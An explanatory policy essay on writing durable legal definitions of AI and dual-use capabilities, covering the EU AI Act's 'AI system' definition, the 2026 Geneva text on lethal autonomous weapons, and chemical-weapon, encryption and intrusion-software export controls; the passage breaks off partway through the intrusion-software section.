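# How to define AI capabilities in law and policy so that the definitions last

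## What a capability definition is and how one fails

A capability definition is the part of a rule that specifies what a technology must be able to do before the rule applies. Governments write these definitions into export controls, AI statutes and draft treaty texts on autonomous weapons, and AI companies include them in the safety policies they publish for their own models.

A rule about a class of products needs a definition of that class, because nobody can enforce or obey the rule without knowing which products it covers. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, makes this point in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how statutes might identify the most advanced AI models. When the scope is unclear, some firms comply with duties they do not have, others break rules they did not know applied to them, and the public pays for the litigation.

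A dispute over electric motors shows the parts of a definition in a simple setting. A US energy statute lets the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", which it defines only loosely. In 2010 the department issued a rule that counted a motor as small if its output was between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. A federal court upheld the rule in 2011.

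The object in this definition is the electric motor. The property is smallness, the measure is power output, and the thresholds are 0.25 and 3 horsepower. The consequence is an efficiency standard. The last part is who may change the definition. The department could set the numbers, Congress could rewrite the statute, and a court could decide how broadly to interpret the word "small."

Horsepower is close to what people mean when they call a motor small or large, but the measures in AI rules usually match the intended property less closely. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, described the property as high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order measured this by the amount of computation used to train a model, until the Department of Commerce could write a technical definition.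 Computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The Institute for Law and AI's paper warns that definitions built from nested proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose.

### Two ways for a line to move

People complain of "moving goalposts" in two different situations. In the first, the definition stays the same while the technology advances past it. US export controls of the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed in millions of operations per second. Commercial computers got faster, and soon machines that nobody thought of as supercomputers exceeded the limit.

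In the other situation, the text changes while the technology stays the same. The EU's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and whether a system is a "safety component" of a product helps to decide whether it is high-risk. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union redefined "safety component" in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They said the old wording was unclear and risked putting too many systems in the high-risk class. Under the new wording, systems that serve only convenience, performance optimisation or similar ends are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A product's legal status could therefore change even if its provider had not altered it.

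Real revisions often mix maintenance with retreat. After ordinary computers had passed the supercomputer limit, the Clinton administration repeatedly revised the number to protect the American computer industry. Whether such a revision is maintenance or retreat depends on whether the new number still picks out the machines the control was meant for, and one cannot tell from the number alone. The difference also matters for design, because a procedure that lets a regulator quickly update an obsolete threshold also lets it relax a threshold that is merely inconvenient.

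### Five ways of failing

Most of the trouble with capability definitions takes one of five forms.

- Over-inclusion: the definition covers things the rule was not meant for, as when a law on "systems that achieve goals in the world" takes in a program that plays board games.
- Under-inclusion: the definition misses things the rule was meant for, as when the same law leaves out a self-driving car that fails to achieve its goals because it cannot reliably recognise pedestrians.
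- Design around the line: developers keep the ability and change whatever the rule measures, for instance by training a small model on a large model's outputs so that its own training run stays under a limit on computation.
- A property nobody can measure: no test settles objectively whether a model shows "high levels of performance" at tasks dangerous to security, which is what Executive Order 14110 asked.
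- Rewriting when the line becomes costly: after objections that California's AI safety bill SB 1047 would stifle innovation, legislators replaced its capability test with a floor of $100 million in training cost.

Widening a definition to reduce under-inclusion tends to increase over-inclusion, and narrowing it tends to do the reverse. Technical progress can cause either problem in a definition with a fixed threshold. If computation gets cheaper, a computation threshold comes to cover ordinary models that many people can afford to train. If training methods get more efficient, the same threshold misses powerful models that needed less computation. Different versions of SB 1047 addressed these two problems. The May 2024 version had a capability test that would have covered future models that matched the performance of 2024's largest with less computation. The final version had a cost floor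 of $100 million, which would have excluded future models that used a lot of computation but cost less than that to train. The floor exempted no one at the time, because any training run that met the computation threshold already cost more than $100 million. It would have affected the definition's coverage only as computation got cheaper, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill before that happened.

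### The legal tests of a good definition

Lawyers have long had standards for legal definitions, though they seldom set them out together. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019, later revised to cover the EU's 2021 proposal) draws six tests from EU and US law. Two ask whether a definition fits the purpose of the rule, two whether it is clear, one whether it is practicable and one whether it is flexible. The paper applies these tests to existing definitions of "AI" and, separately, to definitions that name a particular capability, such as the ability to move physical objects.

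| Test | What it asks | Legal root | Definitions of "AI" | Definitions by capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No over-inclusion | Does it leave out cases that need no regulation? | Proportionality | Fail | Fail |
| No under-inclusion | Does it take in every case that does? | Effectiveness | Fail | Fail |
| Precision | Can one say clearly whether a case falls under it? | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine | Fail | Pass |
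| Understandability | Could a non-expert apply it, at least in principle? | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine | Debatable | Pass |
| Practicability | Is the necessary information normally at hand? | Good legislative practice | Debatable | Pass |
| Flexibility | Will it survive technical progress? | Good legislative practice | Pass | Pass |

Courts enforce some of these tests and may strike down a definition for vagueness. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. The EU's Court of Justice requires that people be able to find out exactly what their obligations are. No similar rule requires flexibility, so an outdated definition stays in force until somebody amends it.

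Schuett scores capability definitions higher than definitions of "AI", but they still fail on fit. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but they pose very different risks. Schuett therefore recommends combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems (an application) built with supervised learning (a technique) and used by police.

The judgment that capability definitions are precise rests on capabilities that a system either has or lacks, but the abilities that worry AI legislators mostly come in degrees. For those, the Institute for Law and AI's paper reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that capabilities are far harder to measure accurately than computation, that good benchmarks for general-purpose models are notoriously difficult to build, and that a model's abilities generally can't be measured until its training is over,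 which is too late for a rule about training. Schuett similarly expects any legal definition of general intelligence to be highly vague. The favorable and unfavorable judgments can both be right. Naming the capability itself removes the risk that a proxy will become outdated, but someone then has to take on a harder measurement problem.

### A worked example: the EU's "AI system"

The AI Act applies only to what it calls an "AI system", apart from a separate regime for general-purpose models, which uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that much of the Act does not apply to a tool outside the definition of an "AI system", while a company that breaks the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

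When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it promised "a single future-proof definition of AI" in its *Explanatory Memorandum*. The proposal defined an AI system as software that developers had built with at least one technique listed in an annex, and that could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by humans. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The definition was meant to be future-proof because the Commission would be able to amend this list.

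The last group on the list was very broad, since much ordinary software uses statistics or search. By November, the Council of the European Union (2021) had drafted a first fix in its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. It kept the list but, to exclude traditional software, added that a system must work out how to reach its objectives through "learning, reasoning or modelling".

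The final law of 2024 has no list in its definition. It follows the wording of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose member countries revised their definition in November 2023. Both texts define an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can affect its surroundings. The OECD adds that systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness, while the EU requires some autonomy and leaves adaptiveness optional. Neither text still requires humans to define the objectives, which may now be "explicit or implicit". This closes a possible gap, because a provider could have disputed whether the 2021 wording covered a language model, whose objectives can be implicit in its training data and which its engineers may not know.

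The table applies the 2021 wording to six kinds of software and compares the results with their status under the 2024 law. The entries for the 2024 law mostly follow the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

| System | 2021 proposal | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled e-mails | In (machine learning) | In |
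| Diagnostic program built from doctors' encoded knowledge | In (knowledge-based approach) | In |
| Chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a preset formula | In (search method) | Out |
| Temperature forecast that repeats last week's average | Arguably in (statistical approach) | Out |
| Database that filters customers by purchase date | Probably out | Out |
| System built with a technique not on the list | Out until the Commission amends the list | In, if it infers how to produce its outputs |

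The newer definition improves on the older one because it excludes trivial software and does not depend on anyone foreseeing the next technique. But it raises a harder question, which is what counts as inferring. *Recital 12* of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, excludes systems that merely execute rules written by people. Yet the Commission includes expert systems, which also run on rules that people wrote, because they reason from those rules to a conclusion. Chess programs reason from rules too, and the OECD's *What is AI?* uses the chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate how an AI system with hand-built knowledge can still do very complex reasoning. The Commission, however, puts chess programs with preset scoring outside the Act, although it names search methods among the techniques of AI. A developer of such a product cannot get a firm answer from the text, because the Commission's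 guidelines are not binding, the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means.

People have long complained that "AI" means whatever machines cannot yet do. Schuett quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's version: "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." The OECD gives the example of software that reads printed text, which the public once regarded as AI and mostly no longer does, although it uses textbook AI methods. Everyday speech can tolerate this, but a statute that worked the same way would stop applying to each technology at about the time it became reliable enough for wide use, and companies could not tell exactly when that had happened. Schuett observes that once legislators have written the criteria down, a shift in what people generally call AI need not affect them.

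The EU's guidance still shows a trace of this habit. To decide whether a system goes beyond "basic data processing", the Commission suggests asking whether its use has been established for many years. That is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of what the system can do. If officials relied heavily on this test, today's machine learning would eventually fall outside the Act simply because it had been in use for long enough.

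The loose definition of an AI system has so far caused fewer problems than one might expect, because it does little to determine who has obligations under the Act. Schuett called the term "AI" in the 2021 proposal an "empty shell", with the substance in the annexes of techniques and high-risk uses. The annex of techniques is gone, but the description still largely holds. According to the Commission, the vast majority of AI systems carry no obligations under the Act. When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they left the definition of an AI system alone and rewrote the definition of "safety component", where a change of wording decides who has to comply with the high-risk rules.

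## Choosing the property to define: autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons would depend on its central definition far more than the AI Act does, because none of the new rules would apply to a weapon outside the definition. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They did not agree on a description of autonomous weapons until September 2026.

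"Autonomous" can mean that a weapon picks its targets with no person involved at that moment, that it understands what its commander wants and works out how to achieve it, or that it keeps learning in the field and behaves in ways nobody planned. Many weapons already pick their own targets, and few if any do the other things, so how much a treaty would change depends largely on which property it defines.

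### Four definitions, three weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. A system still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. The directive separately classes weapons as "semi-autonomous" if they engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen. The definition of an autonomous weapon system triggers a review by senior officials, but US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in its *Defense Primer*.

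The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons by two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it. Under this definition, any weapon that does both without human intervention is autonomous, however simple its machinery, so even a landmine can count as a rudimentary autonomous weapon.

Britain and China set the bar much higher. British military doctrine of 2011, which the Ministry of Defence repeated in 2017, reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent and choose a course of action from that understanding. A working paper that China submitted to the Geneva talks in April 2018 gave five characteristics, and a weapon had to have all of them:

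- it is lethal;
- it operates without human intervention throughout its task;
- nobody can terminate it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and develops beyond human expectations.

Three existing kinds of weapon show how much these definitions differ. A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, for instance, searches for radar transmitters. A ship's close-in defence system, such as the American Phalanx gun, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic mode. A fire-and-forget missile, such as the Javelin, steers itself to a tank that a soldier selected before launch.

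| Definition | Loitering munition hunting for any radar | Ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Fire-and-forget missile aimed at one tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | In | In, but exempt from senior review when it defends a crewed ship | Out (semi-autonomous) |
| ICRC | In | In | Out, if the soldier picks the individual tank |
| Britain, 2011 | Out (follows preset rules) | Out (follows preset rules) | Out (follows preset rules) |
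| China, 2018 | Out (does not learn) | Out (the crew can switch it off) | Out (a soldier picks the target) |

A state can easily support a strict ban on weapons that do not exist. In April 2018 China called for a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as weapons that, among other things, could not be stopped and did not distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would have left every weapon in service untouched. British governments gave assurances that they had no plans for fully autonomous weapons, and their own definition made those assurances easy to keep. A House of Lords committee objected in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of other governments. By 2023 the Ministry of Defence was working without an official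 definition.

Definitions with a high threshold are also easy to escape or hard to apply. A manufacturer could take a weapon outside the Chinese definition by adding an off switch. The British definition requires a test for "understanding", which nobody has. Language models now turn plain-language instructions into plans and carry them out, but engineers and philosophers disagree about whether the models understand anything. Depending on whom one asks, software may have reached the British threshold already or may never reach it.

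The lower definitions have a drawback too, because they cover the Phalanx, which navies have used since about 1980 and hardly anyone wants to ban. At the final expert session in Geneva in August 2026, Norway responded to this problem by arguing that a broad description does no harm if the rules come separately. Close-in defences raise few concerns about human control, so rules about human control would not restrict them. France and Pakistan also stressed that the description imposes no obligations. These statements come from transcripts published by the United Nations (2026), which are unofficial and produced by speech recognition software, so the speakers' exact words are uncertain.

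States that own such weapons have reason to be wary of this argument, because once the description covers a weapon, later negotiators can add rules for it. China told the same session that the talks should leave out long-standing technologies and weapons that international law already regulates.

### The Geneva text

The text came from a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that the CCW's parties had set up. From 2023 the group had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised between sessions. In October 2025, Liu still counted the definition among the main disagreements and doubted that the group would reach consensus (*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

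The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with other technology. The system must be able to carry out three tasks with no intervention by a human operator: identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it. This definition is close to the American and Red Cross ones but adds identification as a condition.

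The specific limits in the December draft would apply only to weapons that met this description. The draft prohibited the use of such a weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. It also called on states to ensure human judgement and control, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. Other weapons would still be subject to the general law of war.

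By the last session, which opened on 31 August 2026, the description had become paragraph 25 of a draft report and had changed in several places.

| Point | December 2025 draft | Draft under debate on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Identify, select and engage a target | The same |
| A person sets the target's parameters in advance | The system stays in | The system stays in, even if a person has determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof" |
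| The personnel behind an attack determine the specific target or group of targets | No provision | The system is out |
| A particular use damages objects or injures people without killing | The system stays in | The system stays in |
| Later change | Modification, and exclusion of some types of system | Modification, and exclusion or inclusion of some types |

The exclusion for targets that people have chosen was the most important addition. Norway called the new version a marked step back. It said it had accepted identification as a further condition because the earlier text made clear that the definition still covered a weapon even when a person had set the target's parameters. In Norway's view, the exclusion narrowed the scope again.

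After the first day's debate, the chair worked on paragraph 25 separately from the rest. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a new proposal on that paragraph alone, dated 31 August. On 3 September the chair asked delegations to leave the paragraph out of their reading of the revised report, according to the transcript (United Nations, 2026). On 4 September the chair put a text on the screen and read out the understandings on which the group had proceeded. A few hours later, the group adopted its report by consensus. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (AFP, 2026) reported the agreement two days later, when the text was still not public. The drafts and the chair's statement show how the group settled each dispute.

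### What a weapon can do, or what its makers meant it for

Israel and India wanted the text to cover weapons "designed to" identify, select and engage targets, rather than weapons that "can" do so. Israel argued that definitions of weapons normally rest on design, which reflects intended use, and that the CCW's protocols already use this language. China wanted to define lethal weapons as those both designed to kill people and capable of doing so.

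One of those existing protocols defines incendiary weapons as munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. White phosphorus causes terrible burns, but a state can keep its white phosphorus shells outside the definition by describing them as smoke or illumination rounds. India acknowledged that the phrase had led to disputes, but argued that "designed to" without "primarily" was different. Dropping "primarily" helps a little, because the definition would then cover a weapon with several purposes, but the main evidence of those purposes would still be the manufacturer's account.

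Norway argued in Geneva that design intent is hard to prove and that most weapons exist to produce a physical effect that armies can use in many ways. Switzerland objected that "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. Ireland called the phrase another loophole.

Their side prevailed. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explains that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, and that neither what a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on design purpose and primary function but had not adopted them.

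A purpose test makes more sense where the regulated item has large peaceful uses, as with the chemicals under the chemical weapons treaty. India raised a related concern that the text could hamper civilian research, because the components of an autonomous weapon, such as cameras and object-recognition software, are mostly civilian technology. But the description covers only combinations that include at least one weapon, so it doesn't cover a camera on its own.

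The capability test and the design test are both hard to apply in practice because much of what makes a weapon autonomous is software. An update can add or remove the ability to choose targets without visibly changing the weapon, so an outside inspector who examined only the hardware could not tell whether it counted as autonomous.

### The dispute over "lethal"

Russia argued that the description had to mention death because the group's mandate concerned "lethal" autonomous weapons. It proposed adding "causing death to a person" after "engage a target". Otherwise, it said, the text would also cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure. The United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force".

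Norway replied that under such a definition one could classify a weapon only after firing it and seeing whether anyone had died. This objection rules out a test based on effects, because officials have to know which rules apply before an attack, and preferably before they buy the weapon. Austria added that "lethal" is not a category in the law of war. Panama pointed out that this law also protects people from injury and civilian property from damage, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the meeting.

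As a compromise, South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person" to the opening sentence while keeping the clause under which a system still fits the description when a particular use kills nobody. New Zealand was cautious about mentioning lethality in the opening sentence and said that, if it was mentioned, the text would have to make clear that the word described what the weapon was capable of.

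The chair's understanding of 4 September fits New Zealand's condition. Under it, "is capable of" covers how a system engages a target as well as how it chooses one, and the opening sentence and the clause on effects form one package. The transcript is garbled here, but it appears to mean that a system with the necessary capability falls within the description whatever happens in a particular use. On that reading, a loitering munition that destroys an unmanned radar station would still be a lethal autonomous weapon.

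### "Specific group of targets"

The exclusion for targets that people have chosen was meant to keep out weapons such as the Javelin. It also covered a "group of targets", which several delegations saw as a gap. Suppose an officer sends a munition to destroy tanks in a certain district. If "tanks in the district" is a group of targets, then a person has chosen the group and the weapon is outside the description, even though the machine decides which tanks to hit and when.

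Pakistan explained that this mattered because, in practice, armies determine groups of targets by their characteristics. If such a group could trigger the exclusion, it would nullify the preceding sentence, under which setting characteristics in advance does not exclude a weapon. Munitions that search a wide area for a category of objects had prompted the talks, but they would fall outside the talks' scope.

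The chair proposed the phrase "specific group of targets". The ICRC wanted "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each object even when several stood together. Brazil, Austria, Norway, Switzerland, Panama and Bangladesh supported the ICRC's wording, as did Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Russia could accept the chair's wording but not the ICRC's.

The chair kept "specific group of targets" and recorded an interpretation that gives the ICRC most of what it wanted. Under that interpretation, the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a category or class, and the system decides which objects within it to engage, the system fits the description.

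The compromise depends heavily on a statement made in a meeting. If states later copy the phrase into a treaty, lawyers could cite the statement as part of the drafting history, but international law treats drafting history as a secondary aid to interpretation. The phrase also has an older use in Directive 3000.09, which classes weapons that engage "specific target groups" chosen by an operator as semi-autonomous, and the US armed forces may keep interpreting it in their own way.

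### How long a human decision lasts

Brazil raised a problem that changing the order of the words could not solve. A fire-and-forget missile reaches its target soon after launch, so the operator can roughly predict the circumstances of the strike. A loitering munition can also be sent after one specific target, but it may search for hours or days. By the time it strikes, the target may have moved next to a hospital, or its crew may have surrendered. Brazil argued that such a weapon raises practically the same problems as one that picks its own targets. It proposed that the exclusion should apply only if the personnel also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

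Ireland stated the objection in general terms, saying that the operator's assessment of the target degrades as a system operates for longer and travels further. Switzerland, Panama, Peru and Nigeria backed Brazil's wording or showed interest in it, while Germany thought it might need some adjustment.

The understandings that the chair recorded on 4 September do not mention time. Other parts of the text limit duration and area, but only for weapons that meet the description. Those limits apparently do not cover a munition that spends two days searching for one particular vehicle.

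As the chair explained it, the September text covers a loitering munition that searches for any radar in an area, but not one that searches for a single launcher its operators have identified. It also covers the ship's missile defence, because the machine selects which incoming missile to shoot at, although Norway noted that some delegations wanted to avoid covering such systems. It does not cover the Javelin.

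The same munition can be an autonomous weapon in one attack and fall outside the description in the next, because the opening sentence concerns what the weapon can do, while the exclusion concerns how people use it. This works for rules about conducting attacks but badly for rules about making or selling weapons, when there is no attack to examine. The December draft had a paragraph on manufacture, acquisition and transfer. The chair removed it on 3 September for a different reason, a disagreement over whether its language should be mandatory. If negotiators restore such a paragraph, they will have to decide whether the exclusion can apply to it.

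### A description that states may reopen

The last clause of paragraph 25 leaves the description open to future understandings and to modification. In December the clause mentioned only that types of system might be excluded, but by August it also mentioned that they might be included. The addition matters if a weapon appears that nobody in Geneva had foreseen.

Several delegations accepted wording they disliked because of this clause. Ireland thought it futile to seek a watertight description before negotiations had begun. Pakistan said that no arms control instrument under the CCW had started with a perfect description of its subject, and that negotiation and practice would refine this one. Norway agreed that states could revisit the text but preferred to start with a broad definition, warning that negotiators would find it harder to widen a definition than to narrow it. Norway's warning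 is sound in a body that works by consensus, because a single state that benefits from a gap in the definition can refuse to close it.

Turkey used the same clause for the opposite purpose. Before the text was adopted, it stated for the record that the description was merely descriptive, that the text created no new obligations, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. It also understood the text to allow a weapon to act autonomously, including to protect itself, within mission parameters that a person had authorised. The flexibility that let some states treat the text as a first step also let Turkey join the consensus without accepting that further steps would follow.

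### The Review Conference and the question of delay

A week after the adoption, delegations met to prepare the CCW's Review Conference, a gathering of all its parties. The United Nations transcript shows that they disagreed about the result. The chair called it monumental. Austria found it well below expectations, complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, and said another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would solve nothing. Russia welcomed the report, saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and hoped the expert group would continue as a forum for discussion.

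The conference met in November 2026. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented the outcome more favourably, as opening the way to an international agreement.

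Campaigners see the long search for a definition as delay. Human Rights Watch (2026) reminded the experts in September that they had spent 12 years in discussion and three in drafting, and urged them to adopt the text and leave further improvements to negotiations. Stop Killer Robots told the August session that reports of autonomous weapons being used and tested on the battlefield were increasing, and that some described civilian casualties. Bangladesh feared that technology would overtake whatever the group agreed.

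Russia and the United States argue for caution because they hold that existing law is enough, as bdnews24 (2026) reported in March. On that view, waiting does little harm. Ukraine, which supported the text, gave a more practical reason for caution. It said an instrument will work only if states are ready to accept it, so it has to reflect the realities of war. A definition that the main military powers reject would bind only the countries least likely to build the weapons.

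The drafting history gives this second argument some support. The disputes about groups of targets and about time concerned real weapons, and hurried drafting might have settled them wrongly. But the drafters did not need 12 years to find the central property, because the US directive had already defined autonomous weapons in 2012 by their ability to select and engage targets without further human intervention. The text of September 2026 uses nearly the same idea. Agreeing on the description also did not lead to negotiations. The states that accepted paragraph 25 in September could not agree on a negotiating mandate eleven weeks later, because they still disagreed about whether to have binding rules at all.

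## Lists, purposes and catch-all clauses in dual-use controls

Unlike autonomous weapons, chemicals, encryption programs and hacking tools are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military or harmful uses. Most people who make or trade them mean no harm, so rules for them have to cover the dangerous cases without stopping lawful trade.

Governments have regulated some dual-use goods, such as fast computers, by setting a limit on performance. They have regulated others based on the holder's purpose, a technical parameter of the item's design, or what the item does. Many governments also use catch-all clauses, which control unlisted items according to their intended use or user.

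### Chemical weapons: a purpose test with lists attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, classifies toxic chemicals as weapons by their intended purpose rather than by how toxic they are. Under its general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose that the treaty permits, such as industry, medicine or research, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, and waterworks use it by the tonne, but a barrel of it dropped on a town is a chemical weapon. The limit on types and quantities gives inspectors something to check besides the owner's account, since a laboratory testing an antidote may need a gram of nerve agent but not a tonne.

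Inspectors cannot visit everyone who holds a toxic chemical, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules. They help determine what states must declare and what the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, inspects. Schedule 1, which carries the strictest duties, covers the most toxic known warfare agents and their key precursors.

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed, and no schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) listed it. According to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), the OPCW's scientific advisers had looked into reports of such agents in 2011, but the published chemical structures contradicted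 one another and nobody could verify them.

The agent was a chemical weapon under the treaty even though no schedule named it, because putting nerve agent on someone's door handle serves no permitted purpose. But listing a chemical also brings it under the treaty's declaration and verification rules, as Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 amendment* explains, and states had no such duties for the unlisted Novichoks. The OPCW's advisers also wanted its laboratories to have reference data on the new agents so the laboratories could recognise them.

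In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an amendment listing a wide family of chemicals, and in November Russia proposed a narrower one. The joint proposal described two molecular skeletons with four variable positions, each of which could hold a carbon group of up to ten atoms. Kelle puts the number of possible molecules at about 300 billion, not counting ring-shaped groups. For the same two skeletons, Russia allowed only one or two carbon atoms at each position, which gave seven molecules. Russia objected that the wide version might include substances of low toxicity, but a chemist could avoid the narrow version by using a group of three carbon atoms.

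The OPCW's Executive Council approved the joint proposal in January 2019. In February it rejected Russia's package of five groups, largely because the secretariat had found that one group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia and Burundi objected to these decisions, which sent both proposals to the full conference of member states. Russia then dropped the disputed group, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). They were the first to the schedules since 1997 and came 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

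That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another agent of the same group. Its structure combined features of several newly listed chemicals, but none of the entries covered it. Kelle concludes that no list will be complete, however long it is.

The general purpose criterion covered this agent too, but that did little to hold anyone accountable. In October 2021, 45 states sent Russia formal questions, and Russia replied with documents that did not answer them. The treaty also let them demand a challenge inspection, which a state cannot refuse, but Kelle notes that they chose not to escalate. He doubts that even these stronger procedures could have shown who used the agent.

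### Encryption: a limit on key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each added bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

The US government classed encryption tools as munitions until 1996, as New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* recounts, and limited the key length of exports. Officials generally moved products with 40-bit keys to lighter commercial controls "regardless of the algorithm used", according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Ignoring the algorithm made the rule easy to apply, although the strength of encryption depends on the algorithm as well as the key length.

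The limit then rose quickly. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001).

| Date | What exporters could ship |
|---|---|
| Until 1996 | Generally 40-bit keys, with some 56-bit exports to banks and US-controlled subsidiaries |
| October 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the maker promised to add key recovery within two years; any length with key recovery |
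| December 1998 | 56-bit keys to almost every country after one review; longer keys to banks, health bodies and online merchants in about 45 countries |
| January 2000 | Any key length to non-government users after a technical review, and retail products to any user, except in seven states that Washington listed as supporting terrorism |
| October 2000 | Fewer restrictions for 23 countries, including EU members, with no distinction between government and private users |

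The Clinton administration offered companies a higher key-length limit in return for key recovery, a feature that gives a third party access to a spare key so that police can read the messages. It largely stopped demanding key recovery in 1998.

The shared control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, had exempted mass-market encryption software of any strength. In December 1998 the Arrangement adopted a 64-bit limit for mass-market products, tightening the common rules in the same month that the United States loosened its own.

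As computers got faster, the encryption allowed under each limit became less secure and so less useful to buyers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in seconds. By the time American companies could freely sell 56-bit encryption abroad, careful customers had reason to want something stronger.

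Such customers could get strong encryption elsewhere. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. PGP used 128-bit keys by 1992. Industry argued that foreign products were also getting better and that making separate versions for the domestic and foreign markets was impractical. The government replied that it should not help to spread encryption even if foreigners could buy it elsewhere. When the Commerce Department took over commercial encryption controls in 1996, the administration exempted encryption from the usual rule that officials consider whether a product is available abroad.

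Companies and privacy groups pressed for looser rules, and some courts sided with them. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the Commerce Department's rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because programmers use source code to communicate ideas. Other courts disagreed, usually because they saw code as a working tool.

The rules of January 2000 were a retreat, since they released the products that the control had been meant to keep from foreign buyers. Exporters still had to submit products for review and report some sales, but key length mattered far less than who the customer was. The key-length limit had given companies a clear answer until then. The control failed because copies of strong encryption software were already abroad, which a more precise limit could not have changed.

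### Intrusion software: a description that caught the defenders

In 2013, after reports that companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the Wassenaar members added controls connected with "intrusion software". They defined it as software designed or modified to avoid detection by a device's monitoring tools, or to defeat its protections, in order either to extract or change data or to alter a program's normal course so that the program runs instructions from outside.

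The drafters left intrusion software itself uncontrolled so that ordinary users would not be exporting a controlled item if they travelled abroad with an infected laptop. Instead, they controlled the systems and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, as well as the technology for developing it.

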